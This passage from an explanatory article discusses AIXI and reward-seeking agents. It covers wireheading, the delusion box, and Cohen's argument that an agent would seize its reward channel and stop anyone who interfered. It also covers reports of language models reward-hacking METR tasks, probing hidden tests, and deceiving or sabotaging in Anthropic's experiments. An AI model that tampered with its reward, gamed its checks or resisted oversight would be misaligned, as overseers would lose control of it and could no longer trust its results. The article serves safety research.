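Wyeth and Hutter suggest that a program that stops printing has merely stopped making predictions, so the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next. They formalize this by replacing the semimeasure with a credal set, which contains every ordinary probability distribution that gives each outcome at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. In the example with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5, the probability of a reward of 1 could be anything from 0.3 to 0.5, depending on how the missing 0.2 is divided.

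An agent with a credal set needs a rule for choosing among actions. Wyeth and Hutter study the Choquet integral, an averaging method from imprecise probability theory. Here it amounts to assuming the worst distribution in the set. Solomonoff's normalization is a simpler alternative that scales up the probabilities until they add to one. The table shows the expected reward for one step under each approach, first with rewards of 0 and 1, then with 1 subtracted from both.

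| Treatment of the missing 0.2 | Rewards 0 and 1 | Rewards −1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Normalization | 0.375 | −0.625 |

The death and worst-case ignorance interpretations give the same value in the first column. Wyeth and Hutter proved that they always do when no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward, because in the worst continuation of any history every reward is then 0. In the second column, the value under ignorance falls by 1, as it would for an immortal agent, but the value under death falls by 0.8.

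The agent is no longer suicidal under the worst-case rule. In the earlier 10-step example, possible rewards range from 0 to 1 before the shift and from −1 to 0 after it. After the shift, the agent assumes that if the percepts stop, it will get −1 at each of the 10 steps, for a total of −10. Living is still worth −5, so it prefers to live.

Assuming the worst can also make an agent take more risks. In the example where the dangerous action gives a reward of 2 and the safe one gives 1, the lowest possible reward is 1, so an agent that assumes the worst expects a reward of 1 at every step after the predictions stop. Always choosing the dangerous action is then worth 4/3 instead of 2/3, which is more than the safe action is worth. If the missing probability represents death in this environment, the agent is reckless.

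Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and don't claim that ignorance justifies pessimism. They suggest looking for a philosophically justified way to normalize instead.

### Giving death an explicit value

The same paper replaces AIXI's sum of rewards with a utility function, which assigns a value to each entire history. Under the death interpretation, it must also assign a value to every history that ends early. Designers would have to decide how good it is for the agent to stop at each point, instead of accepting the default value of 0. They could give an early end a higher value than every possible continuation, which is impossible under the worst-case rule.

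Some utility functions leave the agent with no best policy. Suppose the agent gets a single reward the first time it presses a button, worth $1 - 1/t$ without discounting if it presses at step $t$. Waiting one more step is always better, but never pressing gives nothing, so no policy is best. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, and they prove that a best policy then exists. Continuity here means that events far enough in the future can change the function's value only slightly.

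The worst-case rule also has a computational advantage. For suitable non-negative utility functions, an algorithm can approximate the agent's expected utility with estimates that only rise. Under the death interpretation, this generally fails for a sum that includes negative rewards, because the total can fall when a program is found to print another percept. The advantage doesn't improve the earlier result that a limit-computable policy can come within any chosen margin of AIXI's expected reward, because that result didn't need such estimates.

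Part of the motivation is safety, since a designer might want to specify an agent's goals directly instead of relying on a reward signal. Wyeth says in the post that he doubts it is easy to write a utility function that is both safe and useful.

### Damage, memory and goals

Even if missing probability represents death, it represents only sudden and complete death. The agent reasons perfectly until its percepts stop, and then it does nothing. Martin and colleagues' definition still assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy, so it can represent the agent being shut off but not being damaged.

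An injured robot that still receives percepts counts as fully alive, however badly it now reasons, and so does a robot that has lost its memories, because no probability is missing in either case. The definition assumes that the agent chooses each action from its complete and accurate history, but a real machine whose last 1,000 steps had been erased would choose its actions from a false one.

The same is true if somebody alters the agent's goals. Suppose "left" gives a reward of 0.5 and "right" gives 1, and a technician is about to rewire the robot so that it chooses the action with the lowest expected reward. Over the next 10 steps the robot will collect 5. Unless AIXI has learned otherwise, it expects to keep choosing "right" and collect 10. It might have a hypothesis that rewards stay at 0.5 after a technician's visit whatever it does, and avoid the technician for that reason. But this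 hypothesis would describe a change in the world, not in AIXI's goals. AIXI can directly represent tampering with its reward signal, though, because that signal comes from the environment.

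## Agents that tamper with their reward signal, in theory

Many of AIXI's hypotheses include something that changes its rewards, though none include something that changes how it reasons. The reward $r_k$ arrives as part of a percept, and everything that happens to the percept before it reaches the agent belongs to the environment. If a person hands out rewards by pressing a button, as Hutter suggested, the person, the button and the wire are all parts of the world that AIXI's hypotheses describe. AIXI learns to influence them the same way it learns to move a chess piece.

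Suppose a robot earns a reward of 0.5 per step for sorting parcels. It could instead spend three steps opening the cabinet that contains the reward wire, earning nothing meanwhile, and then send itself a reward of 1 at every step. Over $m$ steps, sorting yields $0.5m$ and rewiring yields $m-3$, so rewiring is better whenever more than six steps remain. AIXI's equation compares these totals and contains no term for the parcels.

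Researchers call this wireheading, after rats that neglected to eat because they could activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centers. James Olds and Peter Milner reported the experiment in 1954. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, includes a small grid world with a tile that lets the agent alter its own sensors. From then on, the agent reads every reward as about $10^{16}$, more than it could earn through ordinary play. The accompanying text calls wireheading the most rational choice for a reward maximizer "almost by definition".

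### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau asked whether other kinds of ideal agent would do the same. They divided the environment into an inner environment, which is the ordinary world, and a "delusion box" between that world and the agent's sensors. Each action consists of a move in the inner environment and a program $d$ for the box to run. When the inner environment sends an observation $o^e$, the agent receives $d(o^e)$. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged.

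The box represents any way a capable agent could control its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers rewards. The problem arises even in this first setup, where the Cartesian separation is intact because nothing can alter the agent's reasoning.

Ring and Orseau compared four agents that plan as AIXI does. The agents differ in their utility functions and in how they weigh the future.

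| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning (includes AIXI) | Total reward | Sets every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching a goal, the sooner the better | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Information about which environment it is in | Does not use it consistently |

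For the reinforcement-learning agent, let $P$ be its probability that the box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. The least favorable case for using the box is that, if no box exists, trying to use one earns 0 while ordinary work earns a perfect 1. Using the box is then worth $P$ per step and ignoring it is worth $P\bar r + (1-P)$. So the agent uses the box at the latest when

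$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that earns 0.5 on average never needs to be more than two-thirds sure that the box exists, and one that earns 0.9 never needs to be more than 91% sure.

The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal, but it also uses the box, because its goal is defined by what it observes. Its utility halves with each step of delay. If it can fake the sight of success in one step and would need five steps to succeed honestly, a probability above 1/16 that the box will work is enough for it to choose the box. Removing the reward channel therefore doesn't solve the problem, and it may make the agent less aware of its surroundings. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their real observations with false ones, while the reinforcement-learning agent can overwrite its reward and still see everything else.

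The knowledge-seeking agent writes the box's program itself, so it learns nothing about the inner environment from the box's output. Ring and Orseau concluded that this kind of agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. It behaves as intended only because its designers wanted it to collect information. Since it values information for its own sake, it has no reason to do a task such as sorting parcels once it understands them.

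Ring and Orseau presented most of their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", without claiming to have proved them. They also assumed that the agent had explored enough to believe in the box, which AIXI might not have done. In environment H, a single action "right" is ruinous. If opening the cabinet is the action "right" and AIXI gives H a probability of one sixth or more, it will never open the cabinet. The prediction that AIXI will seize its reward channel therefore depends on the reference machine, as the prediction about the anvil did.

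Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, the program is either the original or a "simpleton" that always sets its reward to 0. The original sets its reward to 1 at every step, so its total reward equals the number of steps for which its program stays intact. An optimal reward maximizer therefore behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to survive. This makes wireheading more worrying than the rats suggest, because an agent that has secured its reward still has to protect its program. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might look for a safe state in which to use the box, and might hide, negotiate or eliminate threats to reach it.

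### Utility functions in place of reward

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey also argued that reinforcement-learning agents would alter their surroundings to obtain rewards, whether or not they achieved their designers' goals. As Bill Hibbard explains in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Dewey's alternative gives the agent a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each that depends on the behavior it observes, so the agent learns which functions to weight most heavily. Its observations are then evidence about its goal rather than the goal itself. But somebody has to write the rule that connects the evidence to the utility functions, and a mistake in that rule could bring the problem back.

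Hibbard proposed that the agent first learn a model of the environment and then compute its utility from the state of that model. He pointed out that people seem to do something similar. As he wrote, he could not see his dogs, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and cared whether they were happy. Watching a film that evening would mislead his eyes without changing what he believed about the dogs.

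In one of Hibbard's two examples, the environment contains a bit that can change at random only every fourth step. The agent can observe the bit or overwrite its own observation of it, and scores 1 each time it correctly guesses the bit's next value. If it keeps observing the bit, it is always right on three of every four steps and right half the time on the other, for an average of $0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.875$. If it keeps overwriting its observations, it can only guess, and averages 0.5. It therefore does not use the delusion box. Unlike Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent, which only has to predict what it will see, Hibbard's agent has to predict the bit itself.

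Hibbard acknowledged that two examples don't prove that such agents never delude themselves. In a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation, so it lacks this reason to avoid distorting its observations. He did prove that an agent won't choose to rewrite its own utility function, because it judges the change by its current function. The proof assumes that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent modifies itself only if the change is a strict improvement.

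The method's main drawback is that designers have to write the utility function before the agent has a model. They might write "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise" and hope that something in the learned model will match the description. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard accepted that the method would not work in arbitrary environments but expected it to work for machines designed for the physical world. He added that using a reward signal also requires an assumption about the environment, namely that the signal accurately reflects what the agent should do.

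AIXI makes the matching problem much harder. Hibbard's agent settles on one most probable model, but AIXI keeps every program that fits its history, and these programs need not represent the world in the same way. One might simulate atoms, and another might keep a list of people and buildings. A third might generate the right camera images without representing anything that corresponds to John Smith. To define utility on the state of the world, designers would need a way to find him and his health in every program, including ones nobody has seen. The programs share only their inputs and outputs, the actions and percepts. Reward is part of a percept, so Hutter could define it without knowing how the programs work internally.

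Wyeth and Hutter's general utility functions also avoid the problem, because they score histories, and they include Hibbard's proposal as a special case. A history includes the agent's actions, so such a function could give no credit for pleasant images that arrive after the agent has opened the delusion box. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent can't do this, because its goal depends on observations alone. But to use Wyeth and Hutter's approach this way, someone would have to write a function that recognizes every way of faking an image. The mathematics allows for such a function but doesn't show how to find it.

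### Two hypotheses about the source of reward

Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent already had good evidence for the delusion box. A later argument explains why an agent would look for that evidence. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter warned that reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to gain power and intervene in how its reward is provided. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne set out the assumptions behind this conclusion in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). Cohen goes through most of them in a podcast interview with Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

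The argument begins with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which always correctly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives this number as its reward. Designers of real systems have no such measure, but the thought experiment assumes one so that no failure can be blamed on a flawed measure.

The agent's past rewards fit two hypotheses equally well. The distal hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by putting a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, which refutes the distal hypothesis. From then on, the agent's best plan is to control what the camera sees and stop anybody from interfering.

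The conclusion needs several assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do. Cohen's example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out early in each game what earns points.
2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. Cohen has designed an agent that violates this assumption, but he expects normal progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.
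3. The agent doesn't consider the distal hypothesis far more plausible than the proximal one before testing them.
4. A test costs little.
5. The agent has some way to gain lasting control of the signal.

A small calculation shows how the prior, the cost of the test and the agent's horizon interact. Suppose ordinary work keeps the number on the box at 0.6. Holding up a sheet marked "1" takes one step of work, which lowers that step's reward to 0.5 if the distal hypothesis is true. If the proximal hypothesis is true, the agent can leave the sheet there and earn 1 at every step. With $m$ steps left, it stands to gain $0.4m$ or lose 0.1, so the test is worthwhile when $m$ exceeds a quarter of the odds against the proximal hypothesis. If the proximal program is seven bits longer, the odds are 128 to 1 and the threshold is 32 steps. If it is thirty bits longer, the threshold is about 270 million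 steps. (The calculation ignores people who might take the sheet away.)

Chess is closer to the second case. The hypothesis that winning brings reward is very simple. The alternative has to include a planet with a computer that simulates the game, and some way to get the reward without winning. Cohen thinks an agent that plays only chess would never test the alternative, and it's hard to see how it could do so through chess moves.

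An interviewer asked whether training could rule out the proximal hypothesis if engineers held up sheets of paper themselves and pressed a button to signal that these rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent could adopt a slightly longer hypothesis, in which reward equals what the camera sees unless somebody has pressed the button. He thought many such complications might eventually make the proximal hypothesis too implausible for the agent to test, and he wanted people to investigate whether that could work.

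Cohen's agent wouldn't settle for using a sheet of paper or changing the reward value stored in the computer's memory, because people would notice and switch the agent off. Even once people were no longer a threat, it would consider rarer threats such as a comet. If its chance of losing the signal were one in a million, a pure maximizer would still act to reduce that chance to one in ten million. If lasting control of the signal is possible, the agent could still achieve it only if it were capable enough to prevail over anyone who tried to stop it.

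The assumptions about hypotheses and planning describe an ideal agent. AIXI satisfies them almost by definition, since it considers every computable source of reward and values information at exactly what it adds to expected reward. Because it maximizes exactly, it also keeps trying to reduce risks, however small they become. For a trained system, all of these properties are predictions about what training will produce. Whether today's systems pursue reward at all is a separate question.

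The ambiguity affects any learner that receives its goal through a physical channel. As long as nobody has interrupted the channel, past rewards fit both hypotheses equally well, however intelligent the learner is, so any preference between them must come from its prior or some other bias. What an agent would give up by running a test, and whether it could gain lasting control, depend mainly on its situation. Even AIXI might never test the proximal hypothesis if it could only move chess pieces.

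### Reward, utility and the designer's aim

The notation in Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows where the designer's aim and the reward come apart. A person with utility function $u$ looks at the state of the world $s$ and gives an inner reward $\check r = u(s)$. The agent receives only the observed reward

$$r = d_s(\check r)$$

where the self-delusion function $d_s$ is part of the state, so the agent's actions can change it. Suppose a cleaning robot leaves a room 30% clean and its owner gives it an inner reward of 0.3. If the robot has altered its sensor so that $d_s$ always returns 1, it observes a reward of 1. The designer's aim concerns the room, and the reward is the number that arrives. The agent's utility is whatever its equation maximizes, which for AIXI is the sum of those numbers.

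Hutter's original plan, in which people use rewards to dictate what is good and what is wrong, works only if maximizing the reward also achieves their aim. Even before anyone defined a delusion box, Yudkowsky had argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, according to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*. The formal work added the less obvious result that an agent whose utility function contains no reward can still defeat its designer's aim, as the goal-seeking agent does.

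The definition also doesn't require a reward channel, since Wyeth and Hutter's version works without one. Replacing the channel only partly fixes the problem, because the cleaning robot's owner cares about the state of the room, and AIXI's hypotheses have no common way to describe a room.

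## Whether trained deep learning agents behave as reward maximizers

AIXI maximizes reward by definition, but nobody writes AIXI's equation into a neural network. Engineers use rewards to adjust the network's parameters during training, and any aims it develops come from that process. Conclusions about AIXI therefore carry over to trained networks only if training with rewards tends to produce networks that pursue reward.

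### From AIXI to trained networks

Many people assumed that trained deep learning agents behave as reward maximizers. A standard textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning how to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". That is a fair description of the engineers' goal, but readers can easily mistake it for the trained system's goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner collected several such descriptions from well-known works. He wrote that he had believed them himself, even after a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory.

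Work on ideal agents encouraged the same reading. Michael Cohen, for example, expected ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that plan in the way his 2022 argument about reward tampering requires. In *Why focus on schemers in particular*, Joe Carlsmith discusses networks that come out of training with the goal of getting reward in the current episode, meaning the current attempt at a task. He thinks they would plausibly try to seize control of the reward process, but he treats such networks as only one possible result of training.

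Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence and use AIXI theory as formal grounding for discussing systems beyond human level. Stronger systems could approach that limit without coming to share AIXI's goal, because universal intelligence measures how much reward an agent gets, whatever the agent is aiming at. A robot that aims to sort parcels scores as well as one that aims to get reward, as long as sorting brings the reward.

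Turner rejected the comparison between AIXI and trained agents. He agreed that AIXI would kill people and then wirehead forever, unless its reward were something like a constant. (This is too strong, since with some priors AIXI would never try.) But he thought AIXI's behavior had no practical relevance because, as far as he knew, AIXI was not the limit of any real system that people train with reinforcement learning.

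### What a reward does to a network

His case depends on how training works. A policy network assigns a probability to each available action, and its parameters $\theta$ determine those probabilities. Policy-gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms, let the network act and then change the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)$$

Here $a$ is the action the network took after history $h$, $r$ is the reward, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the change. The gradient is the direction in parameter space that most quickly raises the log-probability of $a$. A positive reward therefore makes the network more likely to repeat the action, and a larger reward increases that likelihood more. *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026 by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives the usual refinement,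 in which $r$ is the return, the discounted total of this reward and later ones.

AIXI chooses between actions by predicting the reward they will lead to. In policy-gradient training, reward is used after the network has acted, to scale the change to the network's weights. The network doesn't need to receive reward as an input or predict it, and it can become very good at earning reward without representing it at all.

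In the earlier parcel robot example, opening the cabinet and rewiring the reward yields an average reward of 0.97 per step over a 100-step episode, while sorting yields 0.5. If AIXI has good evidence for these figures, it opens the cabinet at the first opportunity, even though it has never done so before.

Now suppose a network makes one choice per episode, and that it opens the cabinet with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Let $p$ start at one in a billion and let the learning rate be 0.1. The updates are

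$$\Delta\theta = 0.1 \times 0.97 \times (1-p) \approx 0.097 \quad \text{after opening the cabinet,}$$

$$\Delta\theta = -0.1 \times 0.5 \times p = -5 \times 10^{-11} \quad \text{after sorting.}$$

Over a training run of a million episodes, the network has about a 0.1% chance of opening the cabinet. In the other 99.9% of runs, it sorts every time, and each update makes opening the cabinet slightly less likely. If engineers subtract the average reward before applying the formula, as they often do, an ordinary sorting episode changes nothing. Either way, training doesn't push a network towards seizing its reward if it never tries to. Even one success would only raise $p$ from 1 in a billion to about 1.1 in a billion.

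The textbook description is still true in the sense that the updates, averaged over all possible runs, favor opening the cabinet by about $5 \times 10^{-11}$ per episode. But this average push is proportional to $p$, so it is negligible for behavior the network almost never produces. Theorems that guarantee convergence to the best policy assume that the agent keeps trying everything. Turner pointed out that an agent doing this in the real world would quickly kill itself.

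The calculation leaves out the effect of shared parameters. In a real network, an update for one action can change the probability of another, so a robot that learns to fool a parcel counter may also become more likely to open the cabinet. The calculation therefore shows that training on reward doesn't have to produce an agent that seizes reward, but it doesn't rule out that outcome.

### Three hypotheses

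Researchers' accounts of what training produces mostly fall into three groups. The network may pursue reward itself. It may instead pursue something that accompanied reward in training, such as sorted parcels or a satisfied supervisor. Or it may have no general aim, only habits that particular situations trigger.

*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the target state an agent aims at from the success metric used to train it. These are the same quantity in AIXI but can differ in a trained network, and the three hypotheses predict different behavior when the situation changes.

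| What training produced | Offered full reward for unsorted parcels | Moved to a new warehouse with no reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of reward | Accepts | Unclear, though it may act as if someone were still scoring it |
| Pursuit of sorted parcels | Declines | Sorts, and finds new methods if the old ones fail |
| Habits | Accepts only if the offer triggers a familiar response | Repeats familiar movements, even if they no longer sort anything |

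The first test is close to Turner's definition of a "reward optimizer", an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. The second involves a situation that AIXI never faces, because its percepts always include a reward. Most trained networks face it constantly, because their rewards stop when training does. Redwood Research acknowledges that it is unclear what a network that cares only about reward would do in that situation.

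### Turner's argument

Turner expected training to produce agents that pursue things correlated with reward. He imagined a person who rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. At that moment the robot's network is mostly processing information about trash and bins, so the update strengthens the computations that recognize trash and pick it up. It doesn't strengthen computations about the button, because those played no part in earning the reward.

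Later the robot may become intelligent enough to understand the button. It could then predict that pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing, and that the robot would eventually stop collecting trash. If it cares about collecting trash, it has a reason not to press the button. Turner thought people avoid addictive drugs for similar reasons. They come to care about things such as their dogs and can see that addiction would make them care less.

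Turner argued that training can select for high reward without producing agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced humans, few of whom try to maximize their number of descendants. Training that selects for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If reaching a red door is the only way to earn reward, training equally favors agents that seek reward, agents that seek the door and agents that seek red things.

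His claim is narrower than the essay's title. He expected intelligent agents to have some weaker desire for reward, but not as their main motive. In 2023 he added a note that the essay was about model-free policy-gradient methods, which don't plan ahead. He accepted that AIXI would probably optimize reward, and suspected that the important factor was how much of an agent's computation goes to searching through possible futures while it runs.

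### Planners that have to learn what is good

Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, looked at agents that do search through possible futures. Such an agent has to score the result of each course of action it imagines. The rules of chess supply that score, but imagined futures in the real world come with no reward, so the agent has to use a utility function learned from examples. Millidge concluded that nobody could build an agent with AIXI's structure and a fixed, hand-written utility function for a complex goal.

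AIXI doesn't need such a function, because its programs predict its rewards. But AIXI weighs every computable prediction exactly, while a real planner relies on one imperfect estimate and then searches for plans that maximize that estimate.

Such a search tends to find the estimate's errors. Suppose 1,000 plans are each worth 0.5, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will typically be about 0.82, but the plan it belongs to is still worth 0.5. With only ten plans, the highest estimate would be about 0.65. Millidge called this a subtler form of wireheading, since the planner prefers strange situations that its reward model overrates to ordinary success.

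He was fairly hopeful, because a planner that exploits errors in its own estimates will often act incoherently instead of competently pursuing an alien goal, and because developers can correct a learned utility function with better examples. This hope depends on the errors being mostly noise. If an estimate is consistently wrong, for example because it rates work that looks finished as highly as finished work, a planner could pursue the wrong target very competently.

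### Replies to Turner

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, replied in the comments under Turner's essay. He argued that a system that understands the world well will tend to earn more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should favor the first approach over time. Lukas Finnveden explained that this matters most when reward does not perfectly match the task. Turner's red door always coincided with reward, but human raters make mistakes, so an agent that works out what the rater will like can nearly always earn slightly more reward than one that only tries to do good work.

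Steve Byrnes thought the outcome depended on timing. An agent might come to want task completion while it still coincides with reward, and later become capable enough to avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Christiano doubted this would work in practice unless the reward matched the task perfectly. Another commenter, Jacob Cannell, objected that an agent able to predict how a reward would change it should also be able to predict the reward itself, and would then pursue it. Turner replied that people noticed vices were habit-forming long before they knew that brains had reward circuits.

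Pretraining poses a bigger problem for Turner's original argument. A language model learns to predict a huge amount of text before it receives any reward, and that text includes discussions of graders, exams and cheating. The model may therefore begin reinforcement learning already thinking about how someone will score its work, and the updates can then strengthen those thoughts. Turner conceded in 2025 that he hadn't understood this in 2022, and that human feedback might well reinforce thoughts about reward. He still regarded the question as empirical.

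*Physics of RL* uses a small mathematical model to ask when such thoughts would take over. In each training environment, the network either reasons about reward, with probability $p$, or relies on skills specific to that environment. Its expected reward is

$$R = p\, s_{\text{reward}} + (1-p)\, s_{\text{local}}$$

where $s_{\text{reward}}$ and $s_{\text{local}}$ are the average rewards it earns in the two cases. Training can raise $R$ by increasing $p$ or by improving either skill.

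Suppose $p$ is 0.01, reasoning about reward earns 0.7 and local skill earns 0.4. If everything learns at the same rate and follows the slope of $R$, the push to improve local skill is about 80 times as strong as the push to raise $p$. In a single environment, local skill would probably catch up while reasoning about reward was still rare, removing the advantage of such reasoning. But reasoning about reward could be useful in every environment, while each local skill might be useful only in its own. If reasoning about reward transfers perfectly and local skills don't transfer at all, training in 100 such environments multiplies the push on $p$ by 100, making it stronger than the push on each local skill.

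The simulations in *Physics of RL*, with up to 10,000 environments, also show that reasoning about reward comes to dominate once training is varied enough, and that the rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more variety it takes. This counts against Turner's position, because developers train language models on very varied tasks. However, the result assumes that reasoning about reward helps and transfers well, and nobody has measured either in a large training run. Commenters also noted that the paper's model leaves out the extra computation this reasoning takes, and that arithmetic transfers widely too but has nothing to do with reward.

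### Motives that training cannot tell apart

Redwood Research accepts that a network could plausibly pursue reward, because reward is a simple goal that works in every training environment. But it argues that several other motives are plausible for the same reason. A network might care only about the return that follows its current action. Developers usually give language models one reward at the end of an episode, and in that case the return equals the episode's reward (ignoring discounting), so this motive produces the same behavior as pursuing reward. A network might also want to influence what the deployed system does, and would then give up reward whenever doing so helped its current tendencies survive training.

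Two more possibilities lead to the same behavior in training. A "schemer" earns reward to reach deployment and pursue some long-term goal, and a "kludge" is a collection of narrower drives that together happen to earn high reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to earlier work on these categories, emphasizes that all of them would cheat in training whenever that increased their reward. After training, they would behave very differently. A competent reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward when its circumstances changed, but a kludge probably wouldn't generalize to unfamiliar strategies.

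Redwood Research suggests an "honest test" to tell some of these apart. Developers would give a model real control over its own training inside an isolated container, truthfully tell it so, and see whether it set its reward to the maximum. A network that cared only about current reward should do this even if it expected developers to scrap it afterwards, while one that wanted to influence deployment should hold back. The model has to believe the offer, though, and if developers trained it to pass the test, it might only learn to distrust them.

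### Evidence from trained systems

An early experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported on agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. They still played skillfully but missed the reward, so they probably weren't pursuing the coin. The result doesn't show whether they wanted to reach the end or had a habit of moving right. It also doesn't rule out that they were pursuing reward, because an agent that wanted reward and believed it came from the end of the level would have done the same.

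Language models allow something closer to Turner's test because they can understand a task and how people score it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, looked for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) focuses on OpenAI's o3. METR searched for suspiciously high scores on one set of tasks, used another model to flag suspicious runs on a second set, and reviewed the flagged runs by hand.

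An early version of o3 reward-hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks the model hacked in every run. In one case, instead of writing a fast program as asked, it found the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed. RE-Bench tasks let the model see the whole scoring function, which fits with it pursuing a high score. But METR noted that these tasks were also harder and used different supporting software. Seeing the scoring code could equally have triggered a habit.

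METR also checked whether o3 had misunderstood. After one hack, it asked the model ten times whether its plan respected the user's intention, and the model answered no every time. On another task, METR tested four additional instructions, with 20 runs each. Telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference. When the prompt described the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, the model still planned a hack in 14 of 20 runs, though METR thought the model could probably tell that the scenario was artificial. These results are strong evidence that training had not taught o3 to pursue what users wanted.

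METR's results provide much less evidence about whether models pursue reward, because the tests gave them none. METR inferred that the models had learned to cheat for reward in training and carried the behavior over to similar tests. The human experts who attempted the tasks did have a financial incentive to score well, and METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way. In one programming task, o3 often wrote code to read an answer file that didn't exist. That looks more like a habit from training than a plan based on an accurate understanding of the scoring, although a planner with a false belief could make the same mistake.

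In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported on models that learned to hack rewards in training environments of the kind the company uses for its products. Under some conditions, these models also deceived people, pretended to share their trainers' aims, and took actions that resembled sabotage. These results count against the narrowest version of the habit hypothesis, in which a model learns a trick for one kind of task and nothing else changes. They give little specific support to the idea that the models pursue reward, since sabotage need not earn any. Training may have strengthened some broader tendency that includes cheating.

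Reward hacking had not gone away a year after METR's first report. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR normally estimates a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The answer depended on how METR counted the runs with cheating:

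| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. In some runs, the model hid code in intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. This behavior is more flexible than a fixed response to a familiar situation, which suggests that the model was pursuing the score in some way. It doesn't show whether the model pursued a high score for its own sake, as a means to something else, or because apparent success had always accompanied reward. METR was mainly testing capability, and it cautioned that prompts and task wording can affect the rate of cheating.

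Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that OpenAI agents that had attacked another company during a security test seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. Cohen's argument predicts a similar interest in the source of reward. But Ajeya Cotra reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the others, and that agents often helped when it did nothing for their own task. An agent that cared only about the reward for its own episode wouldn't do that. The evidence is ambiguous, though, because many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly and so had little to lose.

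Models' own reasoning provides more direct evidence. *Physics of RL* reports that its author and colleagues have seen models begin to reason about reward during training without anyone intending it. However, a model can reason about reward as a means to some other end.

Future evidence may be harder to interpret. METR warned in 2025 that penalizing the hacks a monitor detects could teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses. In 2026 it added that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might only have learned to avoid detection. A drop in measured cheating would then be compatible with all three hypotheses, and also with a model that does what its users want.

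### How far the AIXI picture misled

People who reasoned directly from AIXI to trained networks treated a system's training signal as its goal. The two are the same in AIXI by definition, so studying AIXI could not have revealed the mistake. The mistake is visible in the policy-gradient formula, and Turner was right to insist on the difference. His predictions were less accurate. Language models now search for flaws in how people score them, which is closer to what AIXI suggested than to Turner's example of a robot that simply comes to care about trash.

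The resemblance doesn't show that the original inference was right, because several other motives would produce the same behavior. Algorithmic probability and decision theory can't distinguish between these motives, because these theories describe what an agent with a given goal should do. Which goals, if any, a particular training process creates is still an open question.

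## Repair with reflective oracles

AIXI theory has made more progress on an internal problem, how AIXI could learn about another agent as powerful as itself, than on the goals of trained networks.

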